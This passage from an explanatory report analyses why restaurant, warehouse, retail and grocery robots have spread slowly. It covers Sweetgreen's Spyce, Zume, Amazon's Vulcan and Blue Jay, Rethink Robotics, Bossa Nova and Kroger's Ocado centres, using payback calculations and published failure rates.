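| $3.5 million | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

These payback times leave out repairs, software and the cost of borrowing. If upkeep came to $50,000 a year, a restaurant with $2.8 million in sales and a 7-point labour saving would take 3.4 years to recover its investment, instead of 2.6. The savings figures also come from the first few automated restaurants, in locations Sweetgreen chose, so restaurants elsewhere might save less.

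The payback period depends on a restaurant's sales as much as on the machine. A restaurant with $2 million in annual sales needs 3.6 years to recover the cost from the same 7-point saving. When a chain's sales fall, it gains less from each machine and has less money to buy them. Sweetgreen's same-store sales fell again in the third quarter of 2026, when an outbreak of a foodborne illness cut traffic, but recovered in October, according to Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026).

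The machine's speed is more impressive than these savings. PYMNTS compares its 500 bowls an hour with the 30 to 45 that one person can make, which implies that it does the work of 11 to 17 people. But no restaurant was employing 17 people to assemble bowls. QSR Magazine put the machine's output at only 50% more than that of a typical restaurant's two human assembly lines combined. At $15 a bowl, a restaurant with $2.8 million in annual sales makes about 510 bowls a day, so the machine could make an average day's bowls in about an hour. Its extra speed is useful only in the lunch rush. Restaurant Dive found one Sweetgreen job advertisement with a starting wage of $16.63 an hour. At that wage, a saving of $196,000 a year pays for about 32 hours of work a day, or four eight-hour shifts.

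Faster service could still bring in customers who would otherwise have left the queue. Fortune reported 10% greater ticket sales at the automated restaurants in late 2023. If that increase lasted, it could shorten the payback period considerably. But only two such restaurants existed at the time, both new, and people may have come to see the robot.

#### Why Sweetgreen sold a machine that worked

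A machine that repays its cost in two or three years is a good investment. Sweetgreen's chief executive, Jonathan Neman, predicted that every restaurant would be automated within five years, according to QSR Magazine. By the time Sweetgreen sold Spyce to Wonder, a food-hall and delivery company, Spyce's machine was in just over 20 of Sweetgreen's 270 restaurants. Wonder paid $186.4 million, with $100 million in cash and the rest in its own shares.

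Automating the other 250 restaurants at $500,000 each would have cost about $125 million. After a year of sharply falling traffic and widening losses, Sweetgreen needed money, and the sale provided it while also relieving the company of the expense of developing robots. Sweetgreen kept its existing machines and agreed to buy more from Wonder. The sale is therefore poor evidence that the Infinite Kitchen failed. The rollout does suggest that even a good machine spreads slowly when each new site requires half a million dollars before it saves anything.

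The price was also more than two and a half times what Sweetgreen had paid, although Sweetgreen had spent money on development in between. Wonder plans 50 to 100 installations in its own kitchens in 2027. Even 50 would more than triple the number in use. Marc Lore, Wonder's founder, says the system makes no errors, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked this. Spyce had reached production, in the sense of routine paid use, but at less than a tenth of the scale Neman had predicted.

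### Zume and the sliding cheese

Zume, founded in 2015, is probably the best-known failure in restaurant robotics. It planned to make pizzas with robots and bake them in a van on the way to the customer. McKenzie explains in *Robot-cooked pizza delivered to your door?* that the plan was appealing because it seemed to remove the two largest costs of pizza delivery, the cooks and the premises.

In practice it did not fully remove either. Robots prepared the pizzas on a production line in a building larger than an ordinary pizza shop. Hull, whose company now owns the technology, says the machines can stretch the dough, add sauce, cheese and toppings, put the pizza in an oven and box it. A human driver then delivered the pizzas in a van with 56 automated ovens, each timed to finish shortly before the van reached the customer's address.

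Zume delivered its first pizzas in September 2016 and aimed to deliver each order in 22 minutes. By 2018 customers were complaining about the pizzas, and the company began shifting to licensing its technology and automating food trucks for other businesses. In November 2018 SoftBank invested $375 million at a valuation of $2.25 billion. The next year Zume bought a packaging company and announced plans for a factory in Southern California. In 2020 it left the pizza business and laid off more than 500 people, including its entire robotics and delivery-truck teams. It made compostable food packaging until it closed in 2023.

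The popular explanation for the pizza venture's failure is that the cheese slid off. Morris (2023), in *High-tech pizza company that raised nearly $500 million*, wrote that this happened as the trucks crossed San Francisco's hills and that customers lost patience. The problem seems to have been real, since QSR Web also says that cooking in a moving vehicle was part of why the venture failed.

But sliding cheese cannot explain why Zume closed in 2023, because by then it was a packaging business that had not made pizza for three years. Clayton Wood, a former chief executive of the pizza-robot maker Picnic, complained to Fantozzi (2023), in *$400+ million ex-pizza robot company Zume shuts down*, that people dismiss pizza robots because Zume failed as a pizza-robot company, "something it had not been for years". Wood had an interest in defending pizza robots, but the dates support him.

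The timing doesn't rule out the robots as part of the problem, though. Zume gave up on them in 2020, little more than a year after receiving $375 million, so it almost certainly had the money to fix them. If the moving ovens had been the only fault, Zume could have baked the pizzas in the building and kept the rest of the production line, since Hull says most of the technology has nothing to do with the vans. Instead it disbanded the whole robotics team, which suggests that its managers no longer believed the business would be profitable even if the cheese stayed in place.

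McKenzie blames the economics. Pizza has a tiny profit margin, and Zume had to recover the cost of its automation from each sale. It also used a large truck for a job that other companies do with a moped. If a driver delivered one pizza every five minutes, emptying the truck's 56 ovens would take more than four and a half hours, so a full truck made sense only where Zume could predict dozens of nearby orders. Zume also charged a premium for pizza that its customers thought was merely "okay". The economic explanation also fits Picnic, which made machines that pressed dough and added toppings in ordinary kitchens. San Francisco's hills could not have disturbed its pizzas, but QSR Web counts it among the pizza-robot companies that met a similar fate.

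Hull doesn't blame the technology, which he calls "fantastic", and says the market wasn't ready. Miso bought Zume's patents in June 2026 and wants restaurant chains to help it develop a pizza robot, so Hull has good reason to praise the technology. But "the market wasn't there" may mean the same thing as "the robots cost more than they saved", since restaurants would have wanted a cheap enough robot in 2018.

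### Growth ahead of the product

SoftBank invested after customers had started complaining and Zume had begun to change direction. The money funded growth before Zume had shown that a single van could be profitable. An investor who values a company at $2.25 billion expects it to become worth much more, and a modestly profitable pizza chain in California could never be. According to McKenzie, investors saw a possible "Amazon of pizza". That expectation makes it hard for managers to spend two years improving a sauce dispenser, and easy to justify moving into licensing, food trucks and packaging, each with a bigger potential market than the last.

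This way of investing works better for software. Once a program works, another copy costs almost nothing, so a company can reasonably lose money while it gathers customers. A robot company that loses money on each machine loses more as it grows unless its costs fall quickly, which they tend not to do. In a 2025 working paper that Rogelberg cites, Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording found that the costs of developing and building robots are falling more slowly than the costs of AI software.

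Miso has raised more than $130 million through over 44,000 investments, averaging about $3,000 each, with most of the money coming from the public rather than venture funds. Its sales and marketing costs rose from $571,222 in 2023 to $4.1 million in 2024, more than ten times its revenue. Miso attributes the increase to campaigns and online promotion for its share offerings. It planned to spend 35% of the proceeds of its latest offering on marketing and 10% on product development, although the 45% set aside for payroll presumably covers engineers too. Miso set the share price itself, valuing the company at about $280 million, or nearly 550 times its 2025 revenue.

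Founders of robot companies often make the opposite complaint, that investors give them too little. Wood told Fantozzi that many of the larger funds refuse to invest in hardware or are very reluctant to, which makes it hard to pay for growth in a new industry. Other financing can be expensive. One of Miso's equipment leases carried 25% interest, according to its accounts. Both complaints can be true, because investors readily fund exciting plans but give little to a company that has a working machine and needs to build 500 more.

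Zume's history alone cannot prove that too much funding caused its failure, but Spyce developed under very different conditions. For four years it belonged to Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain that used the machines in its own kitchens and could compare each automated site with an ordinary one. Neman's five-year promise was as unrealistic as any startup's, but Sweetgreen did not base its spending on it. The chain started with two automated restaurants in 2023, planned seven new ones and three or four conversions for 2024, and measured its savings before ordering most of the machines.

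## Warehouse picking and the problem of unusual items

Warehouses should suit robots better than restaurants do. Storing and picking goods fills whole shifts, so a machine that does it well can replace whole jobs. The owner can also design the building around the machine. But robots could carry shelves long before they could handle the items on them. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but most moved things around, and only a few thousand were arms that could pick up a product or a parcel. Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon's robotics business, gave those figures in an interview that the Chinese robotics publication 具身志 summarises in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

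### Why shelves came first

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots, which it acquired in 2012, drive under a shelving unit, lift it and take it to a worker. They never touch the goods, so they work the same way whether the shelf holds books or shampoo. A robot arm that handles the goods has to be able to grip every kind of product. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics engineers, reports that a single Amazon warehouse stocks more than a million different products. New products arrive all the time, and the warehouse has only approximate weights and dimensions for them. The robot doesn't know in advance an item's shape or how easily it bends.

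Amazon's storage system makes picking harder. The company keeps goods in fabric shelving units called pods, whose compartments are about a foot square and hold up to ten items on average, as Amazon explained when it announced its newest robotic arm in May 2025. Elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out but obscure the view, and an inch-high lip can hide items behind it. Each compartment holds an almost random mix of products, which Amazon has good reason to keep because it saves space and makes it less likely that two workstations will need the same pod at once.

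In such a compartment, an arm can hardly move anything without touching something else. Industrial robots traditionally avoid contact altogether, and Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* notes that even Amazon's earlier arms touched only the top of a pile. *Amazon's new robot is capable of handling millions of different products* (Day, 2022) called one of those arms, Sparrow, a milestone. In 2025, Sparrow still picked only from the top layer of a container, according to *Amazon's Vulcan robot uses force sensing to stow items* (Oitzman, 2025).

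Researchers had worked on the harder problem for a decade. Amazon held its first picking contest in 2015, and *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll 2016) surveyed the 26 teams that had built robots to take items from a warehouse shelf. But the contests of 2015 to 2017 involved tens of products rather than millions. They also left out a warehouse's requirements that every item stay visible and reachable after the robot puts it away, and that nothing break or fall on the floor.

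### How the stowing robot works

Hudson and colleagues' machine stows newly arrived goods in the pods, the reverse of picking. Amazon calls it Vulcan Stow. Amazon Science links to the paper as the research behind that robot, and Aaron Parness, who leads the Vulcan project, co-wrote it. A related robot, Vulcan Pick, takes items out when customers order them. Amazon first tried six of the stowing robots in a warehouse in Spokane, Washington, and then planned to add 30 more.

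A person first checks each item for damage, removes anything the robot should not handle, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person feeds three robots. Each robot has a wall of 32 slots that hold items until a suitable space turns up.

When a pod arrives, four pairs of cameras photograph it. Separate neural networks find the compartments, the bands and the items, and another estimates how far away everything is. The engineers trained the networks that map the items to see through the bands, partly with synthetic images. The software then makes two estimates of the room in each compartment. One is the widest gap that already exists. The other is the gap that would appear if the robot pushed everything to one side:

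available width = compartment width − total width of the items inside

If a compartment is 30 cm wide and holds items 5, 6 and 8 cm wide, the second estimate is 11 cm, even if no single gap is wider than 4 cm. The software uses the larger estimate. If the robot stowed the last item there, the software uses the space the robot measured by touch at the time, which also reflects how far soft items can be squeezed.

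Next the software chooses an item, a compartment and a way of putting one into the other. There may be 32 items and 52 compartments to choose from. The robot can slide the item upright into free space, lay it flat on top of others, or first sweep the contents aside in one of three ways. The aim is to store as many items an hour as possible, so the software has to weigh the chance of success against the time each attempt takes. If the robot has stored N items in time T, an attempt with success probability p changes its expected rate to:

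p × (N + 1)/(T + time if it succeeds) + (1 − p) × N/(T + time if it fails)

The simplest version of the software estimates p from how often each kind of action has worked before, and tries the safest first. A later version predicts p for the particular item and compartment. In a trial on one robot, this raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour, or about 6%.

A second arm then hooks the bands out of the way in less than three seconds. If the robot needs to make room, it slides a thin aluminium plank between the compartment wall and the nearest item and pushes sideways with a controlled force. Sensors measure the space this creates. If the space is too small, the robot sends the item back to the waiting wall.

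The gripper holds the item between two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts. The belts feed the item into the gap while the paddles stay outside, and the plank shields the items already there. The software then checks for a stalled belt and measures the distance between the paddles. If they are still an item's width apart, the item has not gone in, and the robot pulls it back. New photographs then update the map of the compartment.

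The design avoids much of what makes human hands hard to copy. People hold back the bands and rearrange the contents with one hand while pushing the new item in with the other. Amazon gave these jobs to separate pieces of hardware, so the gripper never has to push other items aside with the one it is holding.

### What happened in 100,000 attempts

Human reviewers labelled the outcome of 100,000 consecutive attempts in a working warehouse. An attempt was a success if the item went where it should and nothing fell or broke, and unproductive if the robot failed but kept hold of the item and could try again. The other main outcomes were dropping an item and damaging one. A small number of attempts had other problems, such as an item sticking out or a band left open.

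| Outcome | All attempts | Inserting into free space | Sweeping items aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Unproductive | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Item dropped | 3.8% | | |
| Item damaged | 0.2% | | |
| Other problem | 0.8% | | |
| Average time for a success | | 10.9 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

Sweeps made up a fifth of attempts but accounted for about half of the unproductive attempts and 40% of the defects. Based on the success rates and times, the robot stores about 290 items an hour when inserting into free space and about 156 when sweeping, excluding the time it takes to change pods. It still sweeps because pods fill up, and bringing in a pod and storing nothing in it wastes at least 12 seconds.

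Some sweeps fail because the plank cannot get between the wall and the nearest item. A long, rigid object may not move back, while a soft one can fold around the plank so that the sensors cannot tell whether it has reached the wall. In other cases the plank goes in but does not open up the expected space. In one example, a plastic blister pack lay partly hidden behind the lip, and its ridges jammed the other items as the plank pushed them together. Estimates of available space from the cameras alone were on average 36 mm too low, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. Using touch removed nearly all of the bias, but the standard deviation was still 34 mm, more than the thickness of many books.

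Sweeping also looks worse than it is because the software plans the easy insertions first, which leaves sweeps for the fuller compartments, where any method would fail more often. The 24-point gap in success rates therefore reflects both the difficulty of moving several objects at once and the difficulty of working in fuller compartments.

The bands caused 19% of the drops. In about one stow in 20, the second arm failed to clear them fully, and a band could then fling the item back out. The robot kept going anyway because 60% of such attempts still succeeded and trying took only a few seconds. This made stowing faster but increased defects, and Hudson and colleagues wrote that they would have to change it before using the robot more widely.

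Damage was rare, but its causes show how specific edge cases can be. More than a quarter of it came from items hitting the floor. Another 14% occurred when the robot pushed books in and their pages caught on a neighbouring object and folded back. The gripper crushed some light boxes because it squeezed everything with the same force. Gripping light items more gently would probably prevent the crushing, but books may need their own rules, and other products will have their own problems.

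### Speed, defects and labour

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour on average, 8% fewer than the 243 stowed by people working on the same floor. A robot can easily make up that difference by working more than 20 hours a day, but a warehouse can also staff its stations day and night, so the amount of labour the robot saves matters more than the hours it works.

To store 224 items an hour, the robot makes about 260 attempts. At the study's rates, it drops about ten items an hour and damages one roughly every hour and a half. If a person needed two minutes to deal with each dropped or damaged item, the robot would need about 21 minutes of help an hour. It also takes up a third of the time of the person feeding it, or another 20 minutes an hour. A human stower would need 55 minutes to put away the same 224 items, so the robot would save 14 minutes of work an hour. If Amazon cut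 the defects to a tenth, the robot would save 33 minutes.

The two-minute figure is an assumption, and one worker could collect several fallen items in a single round. People also drop things. But the calculation explains why Hudson and colleagues put reducing defects ahead of everything else, since a person has to pick up an item that falls on the floor, while an unproductive attempt takes up only the robot's time.

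Amazon can get more from the robot by giving it the work people do slowly. The top row of a pod is about eight feet up, and workers need a stepladder to reach it. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would stow 4.5% faster overall and would not need the ladders. This is a much more modest goal than replacing the stowers, but it doesn't require a robot that can handle every item.

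### Passing hard items to people

Amazon deals with most edge cases by leaving them to people. Its engineers designed the stowing robot for 80% of the items in a warehouse, and Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan could pick and stow about 75% of item types. Amazon plans for robots to do most of the work on the highest and lowest shelves, while people handle the middle shelves, the most crowded compartments and delicate items such as containers of liquid.

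A stowing robot can refuse an item with little consequence, because it can choose another of the 32 waiting items and it doesn't matter which compartment the refused one ends up in. A picking robot has less freedom because a customer has ordered a particular item, and the robot has to get it from wherever it is.

*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes an Amazon picking robot whose software first checks existing images of the compartment and sends the request to a human picker if too many other objects block the item. According to 具身志's account of the paper's results for the first three months of 2025, the robot tried to extract the item in 5,157 of 6,561 requests that had passed this screening and reached its station. It succeeded in 4,690 cases, which is 90.9% of the extractions it attempted and 71.5% of the requests that reached the station.

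About 19% of requests went back to people because the robot could not clear the bands or find a safe way to grip the item. The robot did no harm in these cases, but another robot had to carry the whole pod to a human station so that a person could fill the order. The researchers warned that these extra trips could cause congestion, and they wanted better screening so that fewer unsuitable requests would reach the robot.

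Stricter screening would raise the success rate but leave more of the work to people. A robot that accepts only the easiest tenth of orders might have a nearly perfect success rate and still replace very few workers. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of all the work the robot completes, as well as how often it succeeds at the work it accepts.

### Which robots are 99% reliable

Epoch AI counts a robot as doing this task only if it is more than 99% reliable, and named Vulcan as an example of one in production. But Vulcan's published results from early 2025 were well short of that. Even if one counts every unproductive stow as harmless, 4.8% of attempts ended in a defect.

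Vulcan may have improved since then. The roboticists Epoch AI interviewed were also describing warehouse deployments in general, which include much easier jobs than reaching into a fabric pod. One is unloading boxes, which have flat sides and aren't held behind elastic bands. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to do this faster than people.

People may also mean different things by reliability. Amazon's Robin arm lifts parcels from a jumbled pile on a conveyor, and by 2023 it had handled more than two billion of them. In a production test of over two million picks, 具身志 reports, the arm succeeded 92.3% of the time with hand-written rules for choosing which parcel to lift and 93.7% with a model trained on earlier picks. If a failed pick does no damage, the arm tries again. Two independent attempts at 93.7% would move 99.6% of parcels, so roboticists could fairly describe such an arm as more than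 99% reliable even though one pick in 16 fails. Failures cluster on awkward parcels, so the true share moved in two attempts would be somewhat lower.

Retries help much less when a failure leaves something broken or on the floor. Epoch AI's production rating therefore seems right for boxes and open piles but, at least on the 2025 results, generous for the fabric pods. For boxes and open piles, Li, Keipour and colleagues likewise found in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* that robots had recently become robust enough for large-scale use.

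### A forecast that was years too early

Berkshire Grey, which sold picking robots to other companies, had bet that this technology would arrive quickly. In 2021 it forecast that its revenue would almost double every year between 2022 and 2025. Actual revenue in 2022 was $66 million, up 29%, and the company lost about $1.56 for every dollar of revenue. At that growth rate, it would have reached the $927 million it forecast for 2025 in 2033.

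Berkshire Grey grew 29%, but its losses were too large for it to wait eight extra years for its market. SoftBank's 2023 offer was 86% below the price at which the company had gone public two years earlier. Investors who had correctly predicted that warehouses would use picking robots still lost most of their money because they expected it to happen too soon.

Amazon could afford to wait because it was its own customer and had other income. It could even abandon a robot without much harm, as it did with Blue Jay, a system of several arms. Amazon had stopped using it within about four months of announcing it, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). Ten years passed between the first picking contest and the results from Spokane. By then the stowing robots had put away more than 500,000 items. People do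 that job over 14 billion times a year, so together they would match the robots' total in about 19 minutes.

Wider use has taken longer still. Fortune (2025) reported plans for more Vulcan robots in the United States and Germany in 2026, followed by a worldwide rollout. In October 2026, Dresser expected Vulcan to spread further in 2027, while Amazon was on course to more than double its total number of robot arms within the year.

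## Fitting robots into existing warehouses, shops and factories

Amazon could try its Vulcan robots in its own warehouses, with software and staff it controlled, but most robot makers have to install their machines in somebody else's building. The robot itself is then often less than half of the total cost, and a more intelligent robot would reduce only some of the other costs.

### What integration costs consist of

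The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, valued worldwide sales of industrial robots in 2014 at $10.7 billion, or about $32 billion including software, surrounding equipment and engineering. The robots themselves therefore made up about a third of the total. That ratio is old and approximate, but it is a reasonable starting point for an example.

Suppose a factory buys a $60,000 arm to move parts from a conveyor into a machine. At the federation's ratio, the whole project costs $180,000. The split below of the remaining $120,000 is illustrative.

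| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | $60,000 | 33% |
| Site layout: gripper, conveyor changes and fixtures that hold parts in position | $45,000 | 25% |
| Links to stock and order software | $30,000 | 17% |
| Installation, testing and staff training | $25,000 | 14% |
| Safety assessment and guarding | $20,000 | 11% |

Safety approval is a separate cost because someone has to assess the arm, the tool and the surroundings together. An arm that stops when it touches a person is still dangerous if it is holding a blade. The software links are needed because the company's records will be wrong if the robot moves stock without updating the inventory system. Maintenance might add $18,000 a year here.

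Layout can be the hardest of these costs to reduce. In Ocado Group's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nick de la Vega, an executive at the British maker of automated grocery warehouses, says that almost all the American grocers he met had already tried automation in their stores without success. Some systems required a higher roof, and others took up a huge amount of space. Mostly, the machines were less productive than promised, and they disrupted the store. De la Vega was promoting a rival system, which he said would fit into existing stores. It needs about 5,500 square feet, but most of the back rooms he described have 2,500 to 3,500 square feet set aside for online orders, so many stores would have to find more room.

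The project also needs enough work to repay its cost, as Sweetgreen's automated kitchens needed enough sales. If the arm saves 10 cents a part and handles a million parts a year, the factory saves $82,000 a year after maintenance and recovers its $180,000 in 2.2 years. At 400,000 parts a year, recovery takes 8.2 years, and below 180,000 the factory never recovers the money. Even if the robot maker gave the arm away, a factory handling 400,000 parts a year would take 5.5 years to recover the rest.

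A more intelligent robot could lower some of these costs, though it can't make the factory produce more parts. A robot that can pick up parts lying at any angle needs fewer fixtures, and one that learns by watching needs less programming.

### Blue Jay

Even a company that owns the building can find integration too expensive. In October 2025 Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a set of ceiling-mounted robotic arms that could pick, stow and consolidate items in one place, replacing three separate robotic stations. Amazon said Blue Jay had gone from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier systems such as Robin and Sparrow. Its engineers had saved time by using digital twins, or simulations with realistic physics, to work through dozens of prototypes. Blue Jay was already working in a South Carolina warehouse, where it could handle about 75% of item types,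 and Amazon expected it to become a core technology for same-day delivery.

Amazon halted its Blue Jay warehouse robot project in January 2026. People familiar with the project blamed high cost, the complexity of manufacturing the robot and problems implementing it, according to a Business Insider report that Business News Orange County reposted as *Amazon pulls the plug on 'Blue Jay' warehouse robot* (2026). Amazon spokesperson Terrence Clark said Blue Jay was one of several bets on warehouse robots and that other projects would use its core technology. Amazon reassigned many of the people who had worked on Blue Jay.

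Amazon also said that Blue Jay had been a prototype. TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* points out that the company's early announcements had not made this clear. The October announcement had said it was "being tested in production". Blue Jay was still a pilot at a single site. Companies often end pilots, and stopping this one after a few months may well have been good management. But if Blue Jay was a prototype, its development time of just over a year is not comparable with Robin's three or more, because Robin went on to handle billions of parcels.

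Part of the difficulty seems to have come from the layout of the same-day warehouses Amazon designed Blue Jay for. In this type of warehouse, known internally as the Local Vending Machine, nearly all the automation formed one large structure. This left little room to rearrange the hardware, according to TechSpot's *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*.

Combining stations into one machine saves space, but it can also mean that each fault stops more work. Suppose three stations each work 95% of the time and their faults are independent. If they are separate and goods can queue between them, the others can keep running when one fails. If they form a single machine that halts whenever any part fails, it runs only 86% of the time. Amazon has not published Blue Jay's downtime, so this is only one possible reason combining three stations could have cost more than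 it saved.

Amazon is now developing Orbital, a system whose modules it can assemble in different arrangements. According to Business News Orange County's repost, Orbital would suit smaller same-day warehouses and perhaps the back rooms of Whole Foods shops, and could handle chilled groceries. The first warehouse built around it is not expected to open before 2027. Amazon will also use parts of Blue Jay's technology in Flex Cell, a system mounted more on the floor than on the ceiling.

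Amazon would probably have cancelled Blue Jay even if the robot had been more intelligent. Business Insider presented the cancellation as a sign of how hard it is to get training data for physical robots, but none of the reasons its sources gave was about what the robot could see or learn. "Implementation challenges" could include dropped items, so handling problems may have contributed, but cost and manufacturing complexity are hardware problems. Simulation helped Amazon design the robot quickly, but that didn't necessarily make it less expensive to build.

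### Rethink Robotics

Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks founded in 2008, tried to remove much of the cost of integrating robots into factories. Its first robot, the two-armed Baxter, went on sale in 2012 for $22,000. A worker taught it a job by moving its arm through the motions, so the factory didn't need a programmer. The arms yielded if they bumped into someone, so Baxter didn't need a safety cage for many jobs.

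Baxter had a spring between each motor and the joint it moved, which made it gentle but imprecise. The bend in the spring showed how hard the arm was pushing, and the spring softened any collision. But the springs also made the arm wobble, and it could stop several millimetres off target. That hardly matters when dropping a product into a carton, but it is far too much when placing a circuit board in a test fixture. Arms from the Danish company Universal Robots cost more, but they could return to the same point to within about a tenth of a millimetre and could also work without a cage in many jobs. Factories bought far more of them than of Baxter.

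Rethink released a more precise one-armed robot, Sawyer, in 2015. The company closed in October 2018, after raising about $150 million. Scott Eckert, its chief executive, told *The Boston Globe* that sales had been disappointing and that an expected buyer had pulled out.

Imprecision can't be the whole explanation, because Sawyer's specified precision came close to its rivals'. But by 2018, Universal Robots had sold more than 20,000 arms, and other companies were making grippers and software for them. These products lowered the integration cost for the next factory that bought an arm. Rethink had made its robots easy to teach, but a buyer still needed the right gripper and a way to connect the robot to the machine beside it.

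Greater intelligence might have saved Baxter. Human arms are imprecise too, but people can fit a plug into a socket by watching and feeling their way in. A robot that could do the same wouldn't need a rigid arm. Baxter had cameras in its wrists, but the software of 2012 could not reliably guide an arm this way at factory speed. But even a much better Baxter would have faced tough competition in ordinary factory work. When parts always arrive in the same position, a precise arm can repeat one movement all day without needing to see them.

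### Bossa Nova at Walmart

Bossa Nova Robotics made a tall robot that rolled along supermarket aisles photographing the shelves. Software then checked the photos for empty spaces, wrong prices and misplaced goods. The robot was fairly easy to integrate because it used the same aisles as the shoppers and the shop didn't have to move its shelves. In January 2020 Walmart planned to have the robots in 1,000 shops.

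That November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Walmart had ended the contract, when the robots were in about 500 of its more than 4,700 American shops. The pandemic had sharply increased online orders, so many more employees were walking the aisles to collect them. Walmart found that it could get similar results by having those workers check the shelves. The newspaper also reported that John Furner, who ran Walmart's American business, worried about how shoppers would react to a robot.

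Walmart could therefore now get the same kind of information almost free from employees collecting orders. Suppose a robot finds 100 empty spaces a day, and those employees would have reported 80 of them anyway. The robot is worth paying for only the other 20. A more intelligent robot that finds 110 adds 30, which may still be worth less than the robot costs to run. Better image recognition would have made the robot more accurate, but it would not have changed the outcome unless the employees were missing a lot of empty spaces.

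Shelf scanning survived where it was cheap enough. Brain Corp, a robotics software company, said in 2022 that it had put scanners on floor-cleaning robots in nearly 600 branches of Sam's Club, a warehouse chain that Walmart owns. The cleaning robots already drove around the shops, so Sam's Club paid only for the extra equipment and software. With Bossa Nova's robot, the photographs alone had to be worth the cost of the whole machine.

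Walmart might have kept a robot that could both find empty shelf spaces and refill them. But that robot would have needed to handle thousands of different products, a problem Amazon's engineers worked on for a decade.

### Kroger's automated grocery centres

The American supermarket chain Kroger made a much larger commitment in 2018, when it agreed with Ocado to build 20 automated warehouses for online orders, as RetailWire reports. In an Ocado warehouse, crates of groceries sit in deep stacks under a grid. Wheeled robots run along the top, lift out the crates needed for an order and take them to a person or a robotic arm to pick out the items.

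Kroger was operating eight of these centres in November 2025, when it announced that it would close those in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Kroger (2025) expected charges of about $2.6 billion because of the closures and the automated network's failure to meet its financial expectations. It expected its new plan for online sales, which also included more deliveries through companies such as Instacart, to improve profit by about $400 million in 2026.

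#### How few orders is too few

The fees that Kroger paid Ocado give some idea of how many orders a centre needed. In Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025), the company estimated that the three closures would reduce its fee revenue by about $50 million in its 2026 financial year, or roughly $17 million a site. If that fee stays the same however many orders come in, it adds this much to the cost of each order:

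| Orders a day at one centre | Ocado's fee per order |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $46 |
| 2,000 | $23 |
| 5,000 | $9 |
| 10,000 | $5 |

Kroger has not published its order numbers, so the ones used here are hypothetical. The fee excludes the building, the staff and the delivery vans, and few households would pay $23 on top of those costs to have their shopping delivered.

Kroger's closed sites had too few orders. Ocado Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) says they were mostly processing low volumes and acknowledges problems with location and network planning at some early sites. Ocado has an interest in blaming the locations rather than its machines, but Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, gave much the same account to Grocery Dive. He said that Kroger had built the centres outside cities, where too few people ordered and vans had to drive a long way to reach customers, and that the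 centres were "just not processing enough orders to pay for all that technology investment".

The centres also cost more to open than Kroger had expected, according to RetailWire. American shoppers cared more about speed than Kroger had assumed, which favoured shops over distant warehouses. Ron Sargent, Kroger's chief executive, said the company could deliver in under two hours from 97% of its 2,700 shops, according to Newsday. He added that automated centres were doing better in some densely populated areas with strong demand.

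Ocado's British warehouses went through a similar slump and recovered. When online shopping fell back after the pandemic, they ran at as little as 61% of their design capacity. By the first half of 2026 they were at 103%, Ocado Group told investors. The fixed cost of each order is 69% higher at 61% of capacity than at 103%. Growth explains only part of the recovery, because closing a warehouse in Hatfield had raised the figure to 80% at the remaining sites. The closure didn't end the expense, since Ocado was still receiving full fees for the Hatfield equipment at the end of 2025.

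The later part of the recovery did come from more orders, which shows how much volume matters. Sales at Ocado's British grocery business rose 15% in the first half of 2026, while the cost of running its warehouses rose only 2%.

#### Whether better robots would have kept the centres open

Ocado's robots improved while Kroger was losing patience with them. De la Vega said that the productivity of Ocado's warehouses had doubled in two years. Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2025* (2025) forecast that Kroger's Detroit centre would exceed its original design capacity by 50%. The extra capacity is valuable in Detroit, where Kroger has ordered more, but it doesn't help a centre with too few customer orders to use it.

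Better robots would also save labour, but there is not much left to save. Ocado's British warehouses handled 268 items per hour of labour in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a typical order of 44 items takes about ten minutes of work. If labour costs $20 an hour, a robot that did all of that work for free would save a little over $3 an order. Doubling the number of orders at a centre that handles 2,000 a day would save more than $11 an order in Ocado's fees alone.

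De la Vega told investors that a global logistics company has agreed to take over one of the closed buildings and use Ocado's equipment there, because the location suited its business. This deal is the best evidence that the technology worked. Kroger also kept five centres open, but it has not regained its early enthusiasm. It paid Ocado $350 million in compensation for the closures and for cancelling a planned centre in Charlotte. The opening of its next centre, in Phoenix, has slipped by two years, according to the British investment manager Quilter Cheviot (2026).

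Other grocers have run into the same limit or planned around it. The Canadian chain Sobeys closed its Ocado centre in Calgary, largely because Alberta's online grocery market was smaller and growing more slowly than expected. A European retailer that ordered a centre in July 2026 plans to move its existing online orders into it. Ocado Group (2026) expects that centre to open at just over half its design capacity, so the retailer will not have to find all its customers after paying for the building.

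Kroger might have avoided the problem with robots that could walk into an ordinary supermarket and pick groceries from the shelves among the shoppers. It could have started with a few in each shop and moved them to wherever orders were growing, without needing a grid or a new building. But those robots would have to cope with thousands of shops not designed for them, and for now Kroger relies on people to pick the groceries.

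## Household robots and the differences between homes

A household robot has to cope with millions of homes, compared with thousands of shops for a robot that picks groceries in ordinary supermarkets. Few owners will rebuild a kitchen to suit a robot. Homes also keep changing as people buy new pans, move the furniture and leave the dishwasher half full. A T-shirt may come out of the dryer inside out, and Epoch AI reports that a robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out one.

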